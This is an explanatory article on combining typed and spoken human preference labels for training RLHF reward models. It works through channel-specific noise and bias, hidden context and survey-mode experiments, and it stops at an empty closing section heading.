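# Combining human preference labels from spoken, typed and other feedback channels

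## Preference labels, reward models and input channels

A preference label is a recorded human judgement that one AI output is better than another, or a rating from which a developer can derive such a judgement. Companies that build chatbots and voice assistants collect preference labels because nobody has managed to write a formula for what makes an answer good. People can tell a better answer from a worse one, usually more easily than they can write a good one. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which gives each output a score, and then train the chatbot or assistant to produce outputs that score highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

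Some raters read two answers and click on the one they prefer, others listen to the answers, and some type or speak their verdict. Pooling means training one reward model on labels from several of these channels as if they all came from the same channel. This is safe only if people who prefer an answer when they read and click would also prefer it, about as strongly, when they listen and speak.

### From a comparison to a reward score

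*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates a preference label with a case from PRISM, a public dataset of people's conversations with language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is wise to check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer. The reward model's training data contain the question, the two answers and the user's choice, so the developer cannot tell whether the user cared about the correct name, the caution or the extra length.

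Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes the most common collection screen, which shows the rater two answers and a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point scale allows a tie. Anthropic's early work used eight points, which rules out a tie, and then reduced each mark to a winner and a loser before training, which discarded the strength of the preference. Other developers ask for a score from 1 to 5 on each answer and pair the highest-scoring answer with a lower one, or they collect a thumbs up or down on a single answer.

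The standard way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the reward scores of the two answers. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference. Liu and colleagues point out that, for this reason, we can learn only reward differences from comparisons.

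To train the reward model, the developer searches for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable under the formula, a method called maximum likelihood. If 73 of 100 raters chose A, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is the natural logarithm of 73/27, or about 1. The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. A pair may have only one label, so the model has to learn what features winning answers share across many pairs. The formula has no term for how the rater received the answers or gave the label.

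### What a channel consists of

A developer might already have a set of typed-chat comparisons, for which paid raters read two answers side by side, followed written guidelines and clicked a point on an eight-point scale. The same developer might also run a voice assistant that occasionally plays two answers to the same question and asks which was better. The user says "the second one", and the developer wants to add these spoken verdicts to the training set.

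"Channel" covers three things here. The presentation channel is how the rater receives the material, for example by reading or listening. The response channel is how the rater gives the judgement, for example by clicking, typing or speaking. The rater setup is everything else about the collection: the answer scale, screen layout, instructions, pay, device, and who the raters are. *Video in Survey Interviews* makes a similar distinction in its comparison of interview formats, where "speaks question" and "speaks answer" are separate features.

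| Part of the channel | Typed-chat comparisons | Voice-assistant judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation channel | Reads both answers, can reread and skip | Hears one answer after the other |
| Response channel | Clicks on a scale | Speaks; software transcribes the words |
| Rater setup | Paid, with guidelines, eight points, assigned prompts | Unpaid, no guidelines, two options, own questions |

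Every row of the table changes at once, so if voice users favour shorter answers, the developer cannot tell which change is the cause.

In real systems, the presentation channel can change while the response channel stays the same. *Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes two versions of a comparison service run by the data company Scale AI, in which people speak to an assistant and occasionally judge two competing answers. Users read two text answers in one version and hear two spoken answers in the other, but they vote on a screen in both. The listening users also see a transcript and need to play only three seconds of each answer before they vote, so a vote doesn't show that the user heard both answers in full. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks AI models, has participants hold a separate live conversation with each of two hidden speech models on an assigned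 scenario and then choose between them. All of these methods produce voice preference labels, so a developer who merged them would already be pooling labels collected in different ways.

### Measurement effects and selection effects

A measurement effect occurs when the same person gives a different answer because the channel differs. A selection effect occurs when answers differ because each channel has different people or material. *How can the use of different modes of survey data collection introduce bias?* (Tomova, Silverwood and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for surveys, where channels are called "modes". In one of its examples, the US Health and Retirement Study in 2018 randomly assigned some participants to answer memory and reasoning questions on the web instead of by telephone. The web group did better, and scores returned to their usual level when the next wave went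 back to the telephone. Random assignment rules out the possibility that sharper people chose the web, so this was a measurement effect, though on survey test questions rather than preference labels.

The developer's voice data were collected without such assignment, so differences in the prompts could explain differences in the labels. Gosai and colleagues classify 40% of the prompts in their voice comparisons as chitchat and 33% as open questions, while each kind of technical task makes up less than 3%. They note that typed prompts lean more towards coding and reasoning. People who chat may want short answers in any channel. If that is why voice raters prefer short answers, the labels reflect what those users want, and a correction that removed the difference would discard that information. If the reason is that long answers are tiresome to listen to, the labels would be a poor guide for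 training a text chatbot. To distinguish these causes, the developer can estimate channel differences from a bridging sample, a set of items judged in every channel by randomly assigned raters.

Survey researchers explain measurement effects in two main ways. The first is social desirability bias, which means giving the answer one expects others to approve of. It tends to be stronger when an interviewer is present. Few people would be embarrassed to say which of two recipes they prefer, so this bias should have little effect on most preference labels. It could matter when the answers being compared are about sex, illness or politics, especially if the user has to state a preference aloud with others in the room.

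The second is satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer with less thought than the question needs. *Disentangling individual differences in cognitive response mechanisms for rating scale items* (2025) takes a four-step account from earlier survey theory, in which a careful respondent understands the question, searches memory, forms a judgement and matches it to one of the options. A satisficing respondent does some of these steps less carefully or skips them.

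Researchers cannot watch this happen, so they look for signs of it, such as straightlining (giving the same response to question after question) and rounding. In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015) counted how many numerical answers were divisible by five, reasoning that someone who reports 37 phone apps has probably counted them, while someone who reports 40 has probably guessed. Neither sign is proof. For example, people can honestly give similar answers to similar questions (*Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use*, 2025).

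Both signs carry over only partly to preference labels. A rater who clicks the left-hand answer twenty times in a row is easy to spot if the developer has shuffled the sides. Raters can round a score on a 100-point scale but not a spoken choice such as "the second one", so the absence of rounding in voice labels would not show whether the rater was careful.

Some raters may have no preference to report. Opinion research has long found that people asked the same political question months apart often give unrelated answers, because they never held an opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this finding to RLHF and checks raters' consistency in two datasets of human judgements on AI. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point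 scale. These figures do not compare channels, but they mean that a difference between typed and spoken labels may partly reflect how many people in each group had a view at all.

### How far raters agree

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in ratings, from 0 to 1, that comes from differences between the answers rather than from raters or chance. Researchers report it for either a single rater or the mean of a panel. The panel figure is higher because averaging partly cancels out individual raters' quirks.

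The ICC for a single rater can be much lower than the ICC for the mean of several raters. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* (2026), raters scored models' answers to questions about recovery from spinal surgery. For overall quality, the ICC was 0.524 for a single rater and 0.768 for the mean of three. For relevance, it was 0.154 for a single rater and 0.353 for the mean of three. The mean of k raters has an ICC of k × ICC₁ / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC₁), where ICC₁ is the single-rater figure. By this formula, raising the ICC for relevance to 0.75 would take 17 raters.

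Work on preference labels has mostly reported how often two people agree, which is a cruder measure than the ICC. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), which used the ICC to compare read and heard answers, cites earlier agreement figures of 73 to 77% for text summaries and 63% for judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. A developer who buys one label per comparison will therefore get many labels that another person would disagree with. Collecting more comparisons can make up for random disagreement, but not for disagreement that depends on the channel.

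### Why developers pool labels

Cost is the most obvious reason to combine labels from different channels. Lambert puts a small contract for professional preference labels at about $500,000, with delivery over some six weeks, and expects buyers to discard part of the early batches. Audio labels cost even more. In the experiment by Broukhim and colleagues, raters took an average of 136 seconds for a comparison they heard and 79 seconds for one they read, or roughly 45 cents and 26 cents at their pay of $12 an hour. Verdicts from people who are already using a product cost far less, and a company that owns a large stock of text labels has an incentive to reuse it. Survey organisations also mix modes to save money, and to reach people whom a single mode would miss (Hox, De Leeuw and Zijlmans, 2015, *Measurement equivalence in mixed mode surveys*).

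Preference data for AI that is collected through typed comparisons will leave out people who cannot read. *FormBharo* (Dalmia, Midha and Doshi, 2026) makes the case for a telephone agent that fills in health enrolment forms by citing survey data showing that more than half of the women in the poorest fifth of India's population cannot read at all. *Improving Survey Participation in Low-Literacy Populations Through Value-Sensitive Conversational AI* (Maurya, 2026) tested how far voice helps by putting the same ten survey questions to 315 women with little schooling in rural northern India. On average, they answered 46% of the questions in a paper interview, 51% on a web form and 74% in an automated phone call.

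The comparison is weaker than it looks, because Maurya did not assign the women at random and counted answers without checking their quality. Difficulty with reading cannot explain the low figure for paper, since local volunteers read the paper questions aloud and the women could answer orally. Several questions were about periods and contraception, so the women may have skipped some out of embarrassment in front of a volunteer. The web form is the better benchmark for literacy. Women who heard the questions but tapped their answers on a screen completed 68%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the 74% by phone, so most of the gain over the web form seems to have come with hearing the questions. Maurya collected only survey answers and did not test whether the same women would give usable preference labels by voice.

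Transcription software also adds errors to spoken answers. Dalmia and colleagues gave language models either correct or machine transcripts of Hindi recordings and measured how many form fields the models got right. With machine transcripts, accuracy fell by about 41 percentage points for the worst pairing of transcriber and model, and by roughly 7 to 16 points for five other leading models. Losses should be smaller for simple verdicts, because "the second one" is easier to transcribe than a name or telephone number, but they will be greatest for speakers whose accents the software handles badly.

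Lambert stresses that preference labels work best when they concern outputs of the model in training or its close relatives, and a voice assistant's outputs are spoken. Automatic checks cannot replace the labels, because most voice requests have no answer that a program could verify. In Scale AI's voice comparisons, for example, Gu, Gosai and Siegel (2026) class 81% of the prompts as conversational or open-ended. A developer may have millions of words of text comparisons but few spoken ones, and pooling the two looks most attractive in that situation.

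### What the evidence has to settle

Before survey researchers merge answers from several modes, they test for measurement invariance, the condition that a question measures the same thing, on the same scale, in every group or channel. Hox and colleagues first check whether the answers reflect the same underlying attitudes in each mode, then whether a given strength of attitude produces the same answer. They leave out a stricter test, for equal random error, because comparing the averages of two groups does not require it. Random error matters more in reward-model training because it moves choices towards an even split, which in the Bradley–Terry model means that the two answers are equally good.

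A developer with typed and spoken labels faces three questions. The first is whether the two channels measure the same thing. The paid reader may take "better" to mean accurate and complete, while the listener takes it to mean quick and pleasant. Ghafouri and colleagues raise that worry about the word "helpful" even within one channel, since one rater may take it to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. The second question is whether the channels measure on the same scale, so that a gap in quality just large enough for a reader to call one answer better is also large enough for a listener. The third is whether the two channels are equally noisy.

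## What a reward model learns from pooled labels, in theory

The strongest argument for combining labels from different channels comes from robotics, where people give feedback by demonstrating a task, comparing two attempts, pushing the robot's arm aside or switching the robot off. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every such act as a choice by someone who tends to pick the option with the higher reward. A person who switches the robot off could have let it carry on, so the act is evidence that stopping has a higher reward than whatever the robot was about to do.

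For each kind of feedback, their method needs a list of the options the person had and a rule that translates each option into something the robot could do. One formula then gives the probability of a choice:

P(choice) = exp(β × reward of the choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all options

The slope β describes how strongly choices respond to a given difference in reward. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. With two options, the model is Bradley–Terry with the reward difference multiplied by β. To combine several kinds of feedback, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the observed choices and infer which rewards make that product large.

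On this account, a click and a spoken "the second one" are both evidence about the same reward, so a developer who discards either loses information. However, each kind of feedback enters the product of likelihoods with its own options, translation rule and β, whereas pooling gives every label the same ones. The argument therefore supports using both channels only if the developer keeps track of which channel each label came from.

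Thumbs up and down show why the translation rule matters. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded or punished a learner based on how well it did relative to their expectations, so they translate a thumbs down as "worse than I expected". If people expect less from a voice assistant than from a typed chatbot, two users who agree on how good an answer is could give it a thumbs up on the voice assistant and a thumbs down on the chatbot.

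Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested this idea with six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, on ten simulated tasks such as walking and driving. They trained a reward model on each kind and then combined the models. In three tasks, some kinds of feedback were enough to match an expert's performance, while in others the results were much worse than those from training on the true reward. A program generated all the feedback from one known reward function, so they could not test whether people who read and people who listen share a reward.

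### Separate slopes and biases

To see what goes wrong when a developer pools labels anyway, we can give each channel c its own slope and its own bias:

P(A preferred to B in channel c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[β_c × (r_A − r_B) + b_c(A) − b_c(B)]))

Here b_c(A) is the credit that raters in channel c give output A beyond its reward. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model sets every slope to 1 and every bias to 0.

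Suppose that listeners are more generous than readers and rate every answer one point higher. When one person compares two answers, the extra point applies to both, so the label doesn't change. The label can change when the developer builds comparisons out of ratings from different channels. Say that readers would give answer A a 3 and answer B a 3.5. If a listener rates A and a reader rates B, the scores are 4 and 3.5, so A is labeled as preferred even though people in both channels think B is better.

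Someone who hears two answers in a row may also give the second extra credit because it is fresher in memory. If that credit is worth 1 point and the true gap is also 1 point, the better answer wins 88% of the time when it comes second and 50% when it comes first. Shuffling the order gives an average of 69%, from which the reward model learns a gap of 0.8 points. Shuffling keeps the bias from favouring either answer, but it makes listeners look less sensitive to quality than they are.

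Differences in slope are harder to notice, because raters in both channels still prefer the better answer on average. In the table below, the true gap is always 1.

| Source of the labels | Share choosing the better answer | Gap the reward model infers |
|---|---|---|
| Channel with slope 2 | 88% | 2 |
| Channel with slope 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 |
| Even mixture of the two | 75% | 1.1 |

The inferred gap of 1.1 depends on the proportions of the mixture. If 80% of the labels come from the first channel, the inferred gap is 1.6, and if only 20% do, it is 0.7. An even mixture also compresses large gaps, so a true gap of 2 comes out as 1.8 instead of 2.2, which is double 1.1. The order of the answers stays correct as long as every pair has the same mixture of labels.

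The learned ranking can be wrong when raters judge different pairs in different channels. Suppose A is better than B by 1, and C is better than B by 2. If raters compare A with B only in the channel with slope 2, and C with B only in the channel with slope 0.5, the inferred gaps are 2 and 1. The reward model then ranks A above C, although C is better and no rater was biased.

Real pooled data could easily have this pattern, because typed prompts lean towards coding and reasoning and spoken prompts towards chat. Suppose a point of accuracy is worth as much as a point of warmth, but developers learn about accuracy from the high-slope channel and about warmth from the low-slope one. The reward model will then weight accuracy four times as heavily as warmth. It would give a higher score to an answer that gains one point of accuracy and loses two points of warmth, even though that answer is worse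 overall.

The size of a gap also affects the next stage of training. Liu and colleagues explain that developers usually train the chatbot to get a high reward while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal chatbot under this objective multiplies its original odds of giving A instead of B by exp((r_A − r_B)/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty. With τ = 1, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, while the inferred gaps of 2 and 0.5 multiply them by 7.4 and 1.6. The chatbot would therefore change much more on prompts that raters judged in the high-slope channel, even if the true gaps were the same everywhere.

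A slope may be low because raters are distracted, the sound is poor, or some raters have no preference. Jeon and colleagues connect the slope to satisficing. They assume that a person on average falls short of the best available reward by some amount, and show that the choice formula above follows if we assume nothing else about the person. The larger the shortfall, the lower the slope. For two answers with rewards of 1 and 0, an average shortfall of 0.12 corresponds to a slope of 2, and a shortfall of 0.38 to a slope of 0.5. Satisficing here means less than it does in survey research, since it describes how good the choices are and not how much thought went into them.

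*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a learner assumes the wrong slope. Simulated people navigated grid worlds and gave demonstrations, comparisons or stop signals. One learner assumed a slope of 1, and another estimated the slope from tasks whose reward it already knew. When the simulated people were very noisy, the learner with the fixed slope did much worse, while the learner that estimated the slope did about as well as one given the true slope.

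Overestimating the slope did more damage than underestimating it. When the true gap between two answers is 1, a slope of 0.5 gives a rater a 38% chance of picking the worse one, and a slope of 5 gives less than 1%. With the higher slope, such a mistake is almost impossible under the true reward, so when a rater makes one, the fit shifts towards some other reward that explains it better. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on the low side. They studied kinds of feedback that differ far more than clicking and speaking do, so their results don't show how large the damage would be for preference labels, but the reasoning applies to any noisy choice. It suggests that developers should not give labels from an untested voice channel the same slope as labels from careful, paid readers.

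### Biases that depend on the answer

Unlike general leniency, a bias tied to a feature of the answer does not cancel. Length is the obvious candidate, because a reader can skim a long answer but a listener has to hear all of it. Suppose listeners deduct 1 point for every 100 words and readers deduct nothing. Answer A is better than B by 1 point but 200 words longer. Readers choose A 73% of the time. Listeners see a net difference of 1 − 2 = −1 and choose A 27% of the time. In an even mixture, A wins half the comparisons, so the reward model gives the two answers equal scores.

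More labels would only make the developer more confident in that conclusion. A reward model that responds to length would also apply part of the listeners' penalty to answers that people will only read. The model may partly avoid this if it can infer the channel from the prompt, for example because spoken prompts are shorter and chattier. It could then learn to penalise length only for prompts that look spoken. That would help with ordinary prompts but fail for a typed prompt that happened to be short and chatty.

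With a bias like this, one number per feature describes the whole difference between the channels. The difference may also vary from prompt to prompt. For example, a listener may want a recipe one step at a time but opening hours all at once, while a reader wants the whole recipe as a list. The developer would then need a separate reward function for each channel, because no single slope or length penalty converts one set of preferences into the other.

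### Hidden context and the Borda count

If the developer pools such labels without recording the channel, the reward model still produces a single score for each answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) works out what that score represents. An unrecorded channel is an example of "hidden context", the paper's term for anything that affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity or instructions.

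With hidden context, Bradley–Terry training provably ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability that an output beats the others. The count is named after a voting rule that gives candidates points for each rival they are ranked above. The proof assumes unlimited data, every pair being equally likely to come up, and a reward model flexible enough to give each output any score. Under those conditions, the best fit makes each output's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, match its actual wins. An output that wins more often therefore gets a higher score, regardless of how much anyone cared about the result.

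Suppose 60% of labels come from typed-channel users who value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and 40% come from voice users who value A at 0 and B at 5. If raters always choose the answer they value more, A wins 60% of the comparisons and the reward model scores it higher. But A's average value is only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, while B's is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2. The model ranks them the wrong way round by average value because each comparison counts equally, however strong the rater's preference.

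This result assumes that raters never make mistakes, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do when they model choices within a single context. If raters in both channels choose with Bradley–Terry noise and a slope of 1, the typed users pick A only 73% of the time, while the voice users almost always pick B. A's overall share falls to 44%, and B wins. A comes out ahead again only when the slope is above about 1.6. Some mistakes help here because people make more of them when they care less, so how often they make mistakes indicates how strong their preference is, while error-free choices show only which option they prefer.

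With more than two answers, an answer that wins every head-to-head comparison can still fail to rank first. This is a known weakness of the Borda count, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) is one of the works that apply it to RLHF. For example, suppose typed users (60%) rank three answers A, B, C and voice users (40%) rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, for an average of 60%. B gets only 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so the reward model puts B first. Without C in the comparisons, A would have come first. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers the developer included.

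Hidden context is not always harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the ranking will match the average value if the context shifts every output's value randomly and in the same way, as background noise might. The listeners' length penalty fails this condition because it is larger for long answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average values from comparisons alone, however many there are. Ratings avoid this problem in principle, because their average reflects how strongly people feel. But ratings from two channels are only comparable if people use the scale in the same way in both. General leniency would distort ratings, although it cancels out in comparisons.

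A test on real labels used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful of two answers and others chose the less harmful one. The test measured how often reward models preferred harmful content that a chatbot had been tricked into giving to a safe refusal. The reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels preferred the harmful answer in 52.4% of cases, the one trained only on the harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and the one trained on the pooled labels in 25.1%. Pooling also reduced accuracy on the helpfulness test from 72.6% to 68.2%.

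The instructions in that dataset deliberately conflicted, so the difference between reading and listening would probably cause less conflict. The experiment does show that the problem can be detected without a record of the context. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores, then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from the answers. In one version, the answers accounted for 89% of the variation with helpfulness labels and 77% with harmlessness labels, but only 53% with the pooled set. A similar drop after adding voice labels would be a warning, though it would not show whether the channel, the people or the prompts caused it.

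Recording the channel and giving it to the reward model as an input solves part of the problem. In the two-answer example, the model could learn that users who type prefer A and users who speak prefer B. The developer could then train a text chatbot on the scores for typed users and a voice assistant on the scores for voice users. A single chatbot for both groups would still need a rule for combining the scores. Pooling sets this rule implicitly, through each channel's share of the labels. If the developer bought enough voice labels to raise their share from 40% to 55%, B would become the preferred answer even though no user's preference had changed.

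### Separating selection from measurement

Knowing the channel still doesn't explain why its labels differ. Tomova and colleagues use causal diagrams to separate the possible reasons in surveys. An arrow in such a diagram means that one thing affects another. Here is a version for preference labels:

```
prompt and rater ───> preference ───> recorded label
        │                                   ▲
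        └──────────> channel ───────────────┘
```

The arrow from the channel to the recorded label represents the measurement effect, and the arrow from the prompt and rater to the channel represents selection. Without selection, a developer could remove the measurement effect by comparing labels only within each channel or by adding a channel term to the model. Tomova and colleagues call this conditioning on the mode, and warn that it can create a new bias when people choose their own mode.

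In their survey example, researchers want to know whether depression affects drinking. Both may make people less willing to do a face-to-face interview. Among those who agree, depression and drinking can then appear related in a way that they are not in the whole population. Epidemiologists call this collider bias because, in a causal diagram, the arrows from depression and drinking meet at participation, which the researchers hold fixed by studying only the people they interviewed.

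The same thing could happen with preference labels. Suppose people speak to an assistant either because their question is simple or because they are in a hurry, and that being in a hurry is unrelated to how hard the question is. Someone who asks a hard question aloud is then probably in a hurry, since the question isn't simple. Among the voice labels, people will seem to prefer short answers because their questions are hard, when the real reason is that they have little time. Randomly assigning raters to channels, as in a bridging sample, prevents this because the prompt and rater no longer influence the channel.

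Jeon and colleagues ran into a related problem in robotics. Multiplying the probabilities of separate pieces of feedback is valid only if the pieces are independent given the reward. That is reasonable when the researcher chooses the kind of feedback. When people choose for themselves, their choice is also evidence. For example, someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path probably thinks no correction would have been enough. In simulations, a learner that took this choice into account did better if people chose their kind of feedback sensibly, and worse if they chose it at random.

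The survey diagrams also leave out an arrow from the channel to the preference itself, which preference labels may need. The number of cigarettes someone smokes doesn't depend on whether an interviewer or a web form asks about it, so the survey mode can distort only the reported number. But people may really like a long answer less when they hear it than when they read it. In that case, the label correctly records a preference that the channel has changed.

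Written as a formula, measurement invariance means that the channel has no effect on the label once we know the preference:

P(label | preference, channel) = P(label | preference)

In the model with separate slopes and biases, comparisons meet the invariance condition if the channels share the same rewards and slope and no bias favours one answer over another. Channels can differ in general leniency, because it affects both answers equally and cancels. Ratings also require equal leniency across channels. Average labels can still differ between channels, since the prompts may differ.

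A difference in random error alone can break invariance, because the slope depends on both how much raters care about a difference in quality and how noisy their choices are. Doubling the noise has the same effect on the labels as halving the slope.

### Which channel is right

The length-penalty example assumed that readers were right and listeners were biased. The mathematics would work equally well if listeners' preferences were the true reward and readers were too tolerant of long answers, so choosing between these descriptions means deciding what the labels are for.

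*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, they apply the developer's judgement to cases the developer has no time to look at, and the developer can overrule them freely. In the second, evidence, they help the developer learn a fact or what a community thinks. In the third, authority, their decision counts even if the developer disagrees, because they represent the public, much as a jury does.

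Coyne recommends different roles for different questions but does not discuss input channels. In the last column of this table, we infer what each role would imply if typed and spoken labels disagreed.

| What raters judge | Recommended role | Labels to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and style | Extension | Those closest to the developer's own verdict on how the product should read or sound |
| Whether a drug dose is correct | Evidence about a fact | Those from the channel where raters catch more errors |
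| Whether a word is offensive | Evidence about a community's views | Those from a representative sample, keeping the split in opinion |
| Whether a chatbot should take sides in a political dispute | Authority | Those from a randomly chosen, representative group, whichever channel its members use |

How to interpret disagreement also depends on the raters' role. If raters are supposed to find a fact or follow company policy, low agreement between channels suggests that at least one channel is unreliable. If they are supposed to reflect the range of views in a population, Coyne argues that we shouldn't expect them to agree, and that removing raters who differ from the majority would defeat the purpose. For the same reason, correcting spoken labels to resemble typed ones could be sensible when the labels concern drug doses but wrong when they concern offensive language, particularly if people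 who cannot read can only take part by voice.

Pooling can combine labels from raters who were given conflicting roles. When OpenAI collected labels for InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, it tended to reject applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time, which Coyne classes as extension. Anthropic's early project mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne classes as evidence. A developer who combined labels from two such projects would get scores that follow company policy in some places and raters' own views in others. Coyne considers extension and authority incompatible, because choosing raters for their agreement with the developer removes the independence that would give them authority. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the developer wants to track the facts or the community's opinion.

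Coyne proposes splitting the task into separate questions, each with its own raters, instructions and way of combining labels. This makes the conflicts visible, but Coyne acknowledges that it doesn't settle how much each question should count in the final reward.

The typical voice user, who has no guidelines and is asked only which answer was better, is hard to classify. Coyne suggests that answering such an open question can be an exercise of authority, since the question isn't about a fact. But authority requires a random or representative group, and people who own a voice assistant are neither. Their labels are better treated as evidence of what voice users like, which is what a developer needs to improve the voice assistant. Using the same labels to train a text chatbot also requires assuming that these people would make the same choices if they were reading.

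## Survey experiments that compare spoken and typed answers

Survey researchers have tested assumptions of this kind by randomly assigning people to speak or type their answers. The answers are mostly people's reports about their own lives and opinions, not choices between two AI outputs. The experiments are still useful here because random assignment rules out selection effects, at least at the start.

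### Voice and text interviews on iPhones

Schober and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the developer's problem. In spring 2012 they interviewed 634 iPhone users, who had agreed to take part before they knew the interview format. The researchers randomly assigned each user to a phone call or text messages, and to a professional interviewer or an automated system. All four groups got the same 32 questions, in the same words, through the phone's ordinary calling or messaging app.

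Eight questions asked for a number, such as how many apps the person had installed. Seven asked for opinions on the same five-point scale, from "strongly favor" to "strongly oppose". Another fifteen had answers that people might be embarrassed to give, for example about smoking, sexual partners or how rarely they read a newspaper. People answering by text chose an option by sending a single character, such as "Y" or "b", so they were closer to raters who click than to raters who write out their reasons.

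People rounded less by text. On four of the eight number questions, the share giving a figure that ended in 0 or 5 was between 12 and more than 30 percentage points lower than by voice. They also admitted to more, and some of the resulting estimates differed a good deal:

| Survey answer | By voice | By text |
|---|---|---|
| Has ever been a smoker | 36.6% | 46.4% |
| Exercises less than once a week | 12.9% | 25.4% |
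| Average number of apps on the phone | 42.8 | 50.7 |
| Average number of songs on the phone | 692 | 480 |

The result for straightlining is weaker. Schober and colleagues counted respondents as straightlining if they chose the same option for at least six of the seven opinion questions. The odds of straightlining by text were 0.52 times the odds by voice (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.99), so the data are compatible with anything from almost no reduction in the odds to a reduction of almost three quarters.

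People disclosed more to the automated systems than to human interviewers, especially about drinking, religious attendance and newspaper reading, but they rounded and straightlined about as much with both. A developer therefore can't assume that people will answer spoken questions as carefully as written ones just because no human is listening.

Schober and colleagues infer that the text answers were more accurate because earlier research found that unrounded numbers and embarrassing admissions are more likely to be true. They did not check anyone's phone to count the apps. The result could also reflect who took part. Of the people invited to an interview with a human, 72% completed it by text and 52% by voice. The groups that took part were similar in age, education, income and other recorded characteristics, and Schober and colleagues find it hard to see why people who round their answers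 would be keener to talk than to text. Their argument is reasonable, but the groups could still differ in some trait that nobody recorded.

### Time pressure, social presence and a lasting record

One explanation for the rounding is time pressure, since people are expected to reply quickly on the phone but can take their time with a text. The median gap between turns was 4 seconds by voice and nearly 16 seconds by text, which leaves time to open the phone's settings and count. The slower half of the text interviews contained less rounding than the faster half. Speed made no such difference in the voice interviews, perhaps because even the slow ones were quick.

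This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody assigned people to text slowly. Careful people may both take their time and count their apps. The same data gave little support to a rival explanation, that distraction lowers the quality of answers. Text respondents were much more likely to be chatting with someone else, watching television or cooking during the interview, but Schober and colleagues found no sign that this made their answers worse. Voice respondents complained more about background noise (29% against 12%).

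The second explanation, social presence, is the sense that someone is there and may be judging. It explains well why people disclose more to automated systems. But the gain from texting was about as large when a machine asked the questions as when a person did, so a human judge can't fully explain it. Saying embarrassing things aloud may be unpleasant in itself, or the speaker may worry about who is in the room.

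People disclosed more by text even though text messages leave a lasting record that a partner or employer might find. Either few people thought about the record, or the greater privacy while answering outweighed the risk of someone finding it.

The voice respondents both heard the questions and spoke the answers, and either could have caused the difference. *Video in Survey Interviews*, with 1,067 respondents, helps to separate the two. One group spoke to a live interviewer by video. A second watched recordings of the same interviewers reading the questions and then clicked or typed the answers, and a third filled in an ordinary web survey. The live group was more likely than the web group to round at least once, and it disclosed less. The recording group rounded no more than the web group and disclosed more than the live group. The effects therefore seem to need an interviewer who is waiting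 for the reply, since hearing a recorded interviewer read the questions was not enough to produce them.

Live interviews also had the most skipped questions. In them, 4.3% of people skipped at least one question, compared with 0.5% on the web, mainly because of two questions about sex and pornography. The groups in this study were less comparable than those in the iPhone experiment. People invited to a live interview had to book an appointment, and the researchers had to invite many more people to live interviews than to the other formats, so the comparison depends partly on statistical adjustment for age, education and similar traits.

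The two experiments gave conflicting results on straightlining. People straightlined less in live video interviews than in either self-administered format, but in the iPhone study they straightlined more in phone calls than by text. Seeing an attentive face may keep people engaged in a way that hearing a voice on the phone doesn't. But the interval in the iPhone study is wide, so it is safer to conclude that we don't know whether speaking makes people straightline.

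For disclosure, there is better evidence that the more embarrassing answers are the true ones. In *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys*, Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau (2008) randomly assigned recent university graduates to a telephone interviewer, an automated telephone system or a web form, and checked their answers about their academic records against the university's files. Graduates reported more sensitive information, and reported it more accurately, on the web than to the interviewer, with the automated system in between. The files also showed who had not responded, so the researchers could separate the survey method's effect on the answers from its effect on who responded.

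Preference labels rarely allow such a check, because there is no equivalent of the university's record of failed courses for which of two poems a rater really preferred. If spoken and typed preference labels differ on an embarrassing topic, these results give a developer reason to suspect that the spoken ones are more guarded, but the developer usually can't confirm it.

### Politeness to a computer that asks about itself

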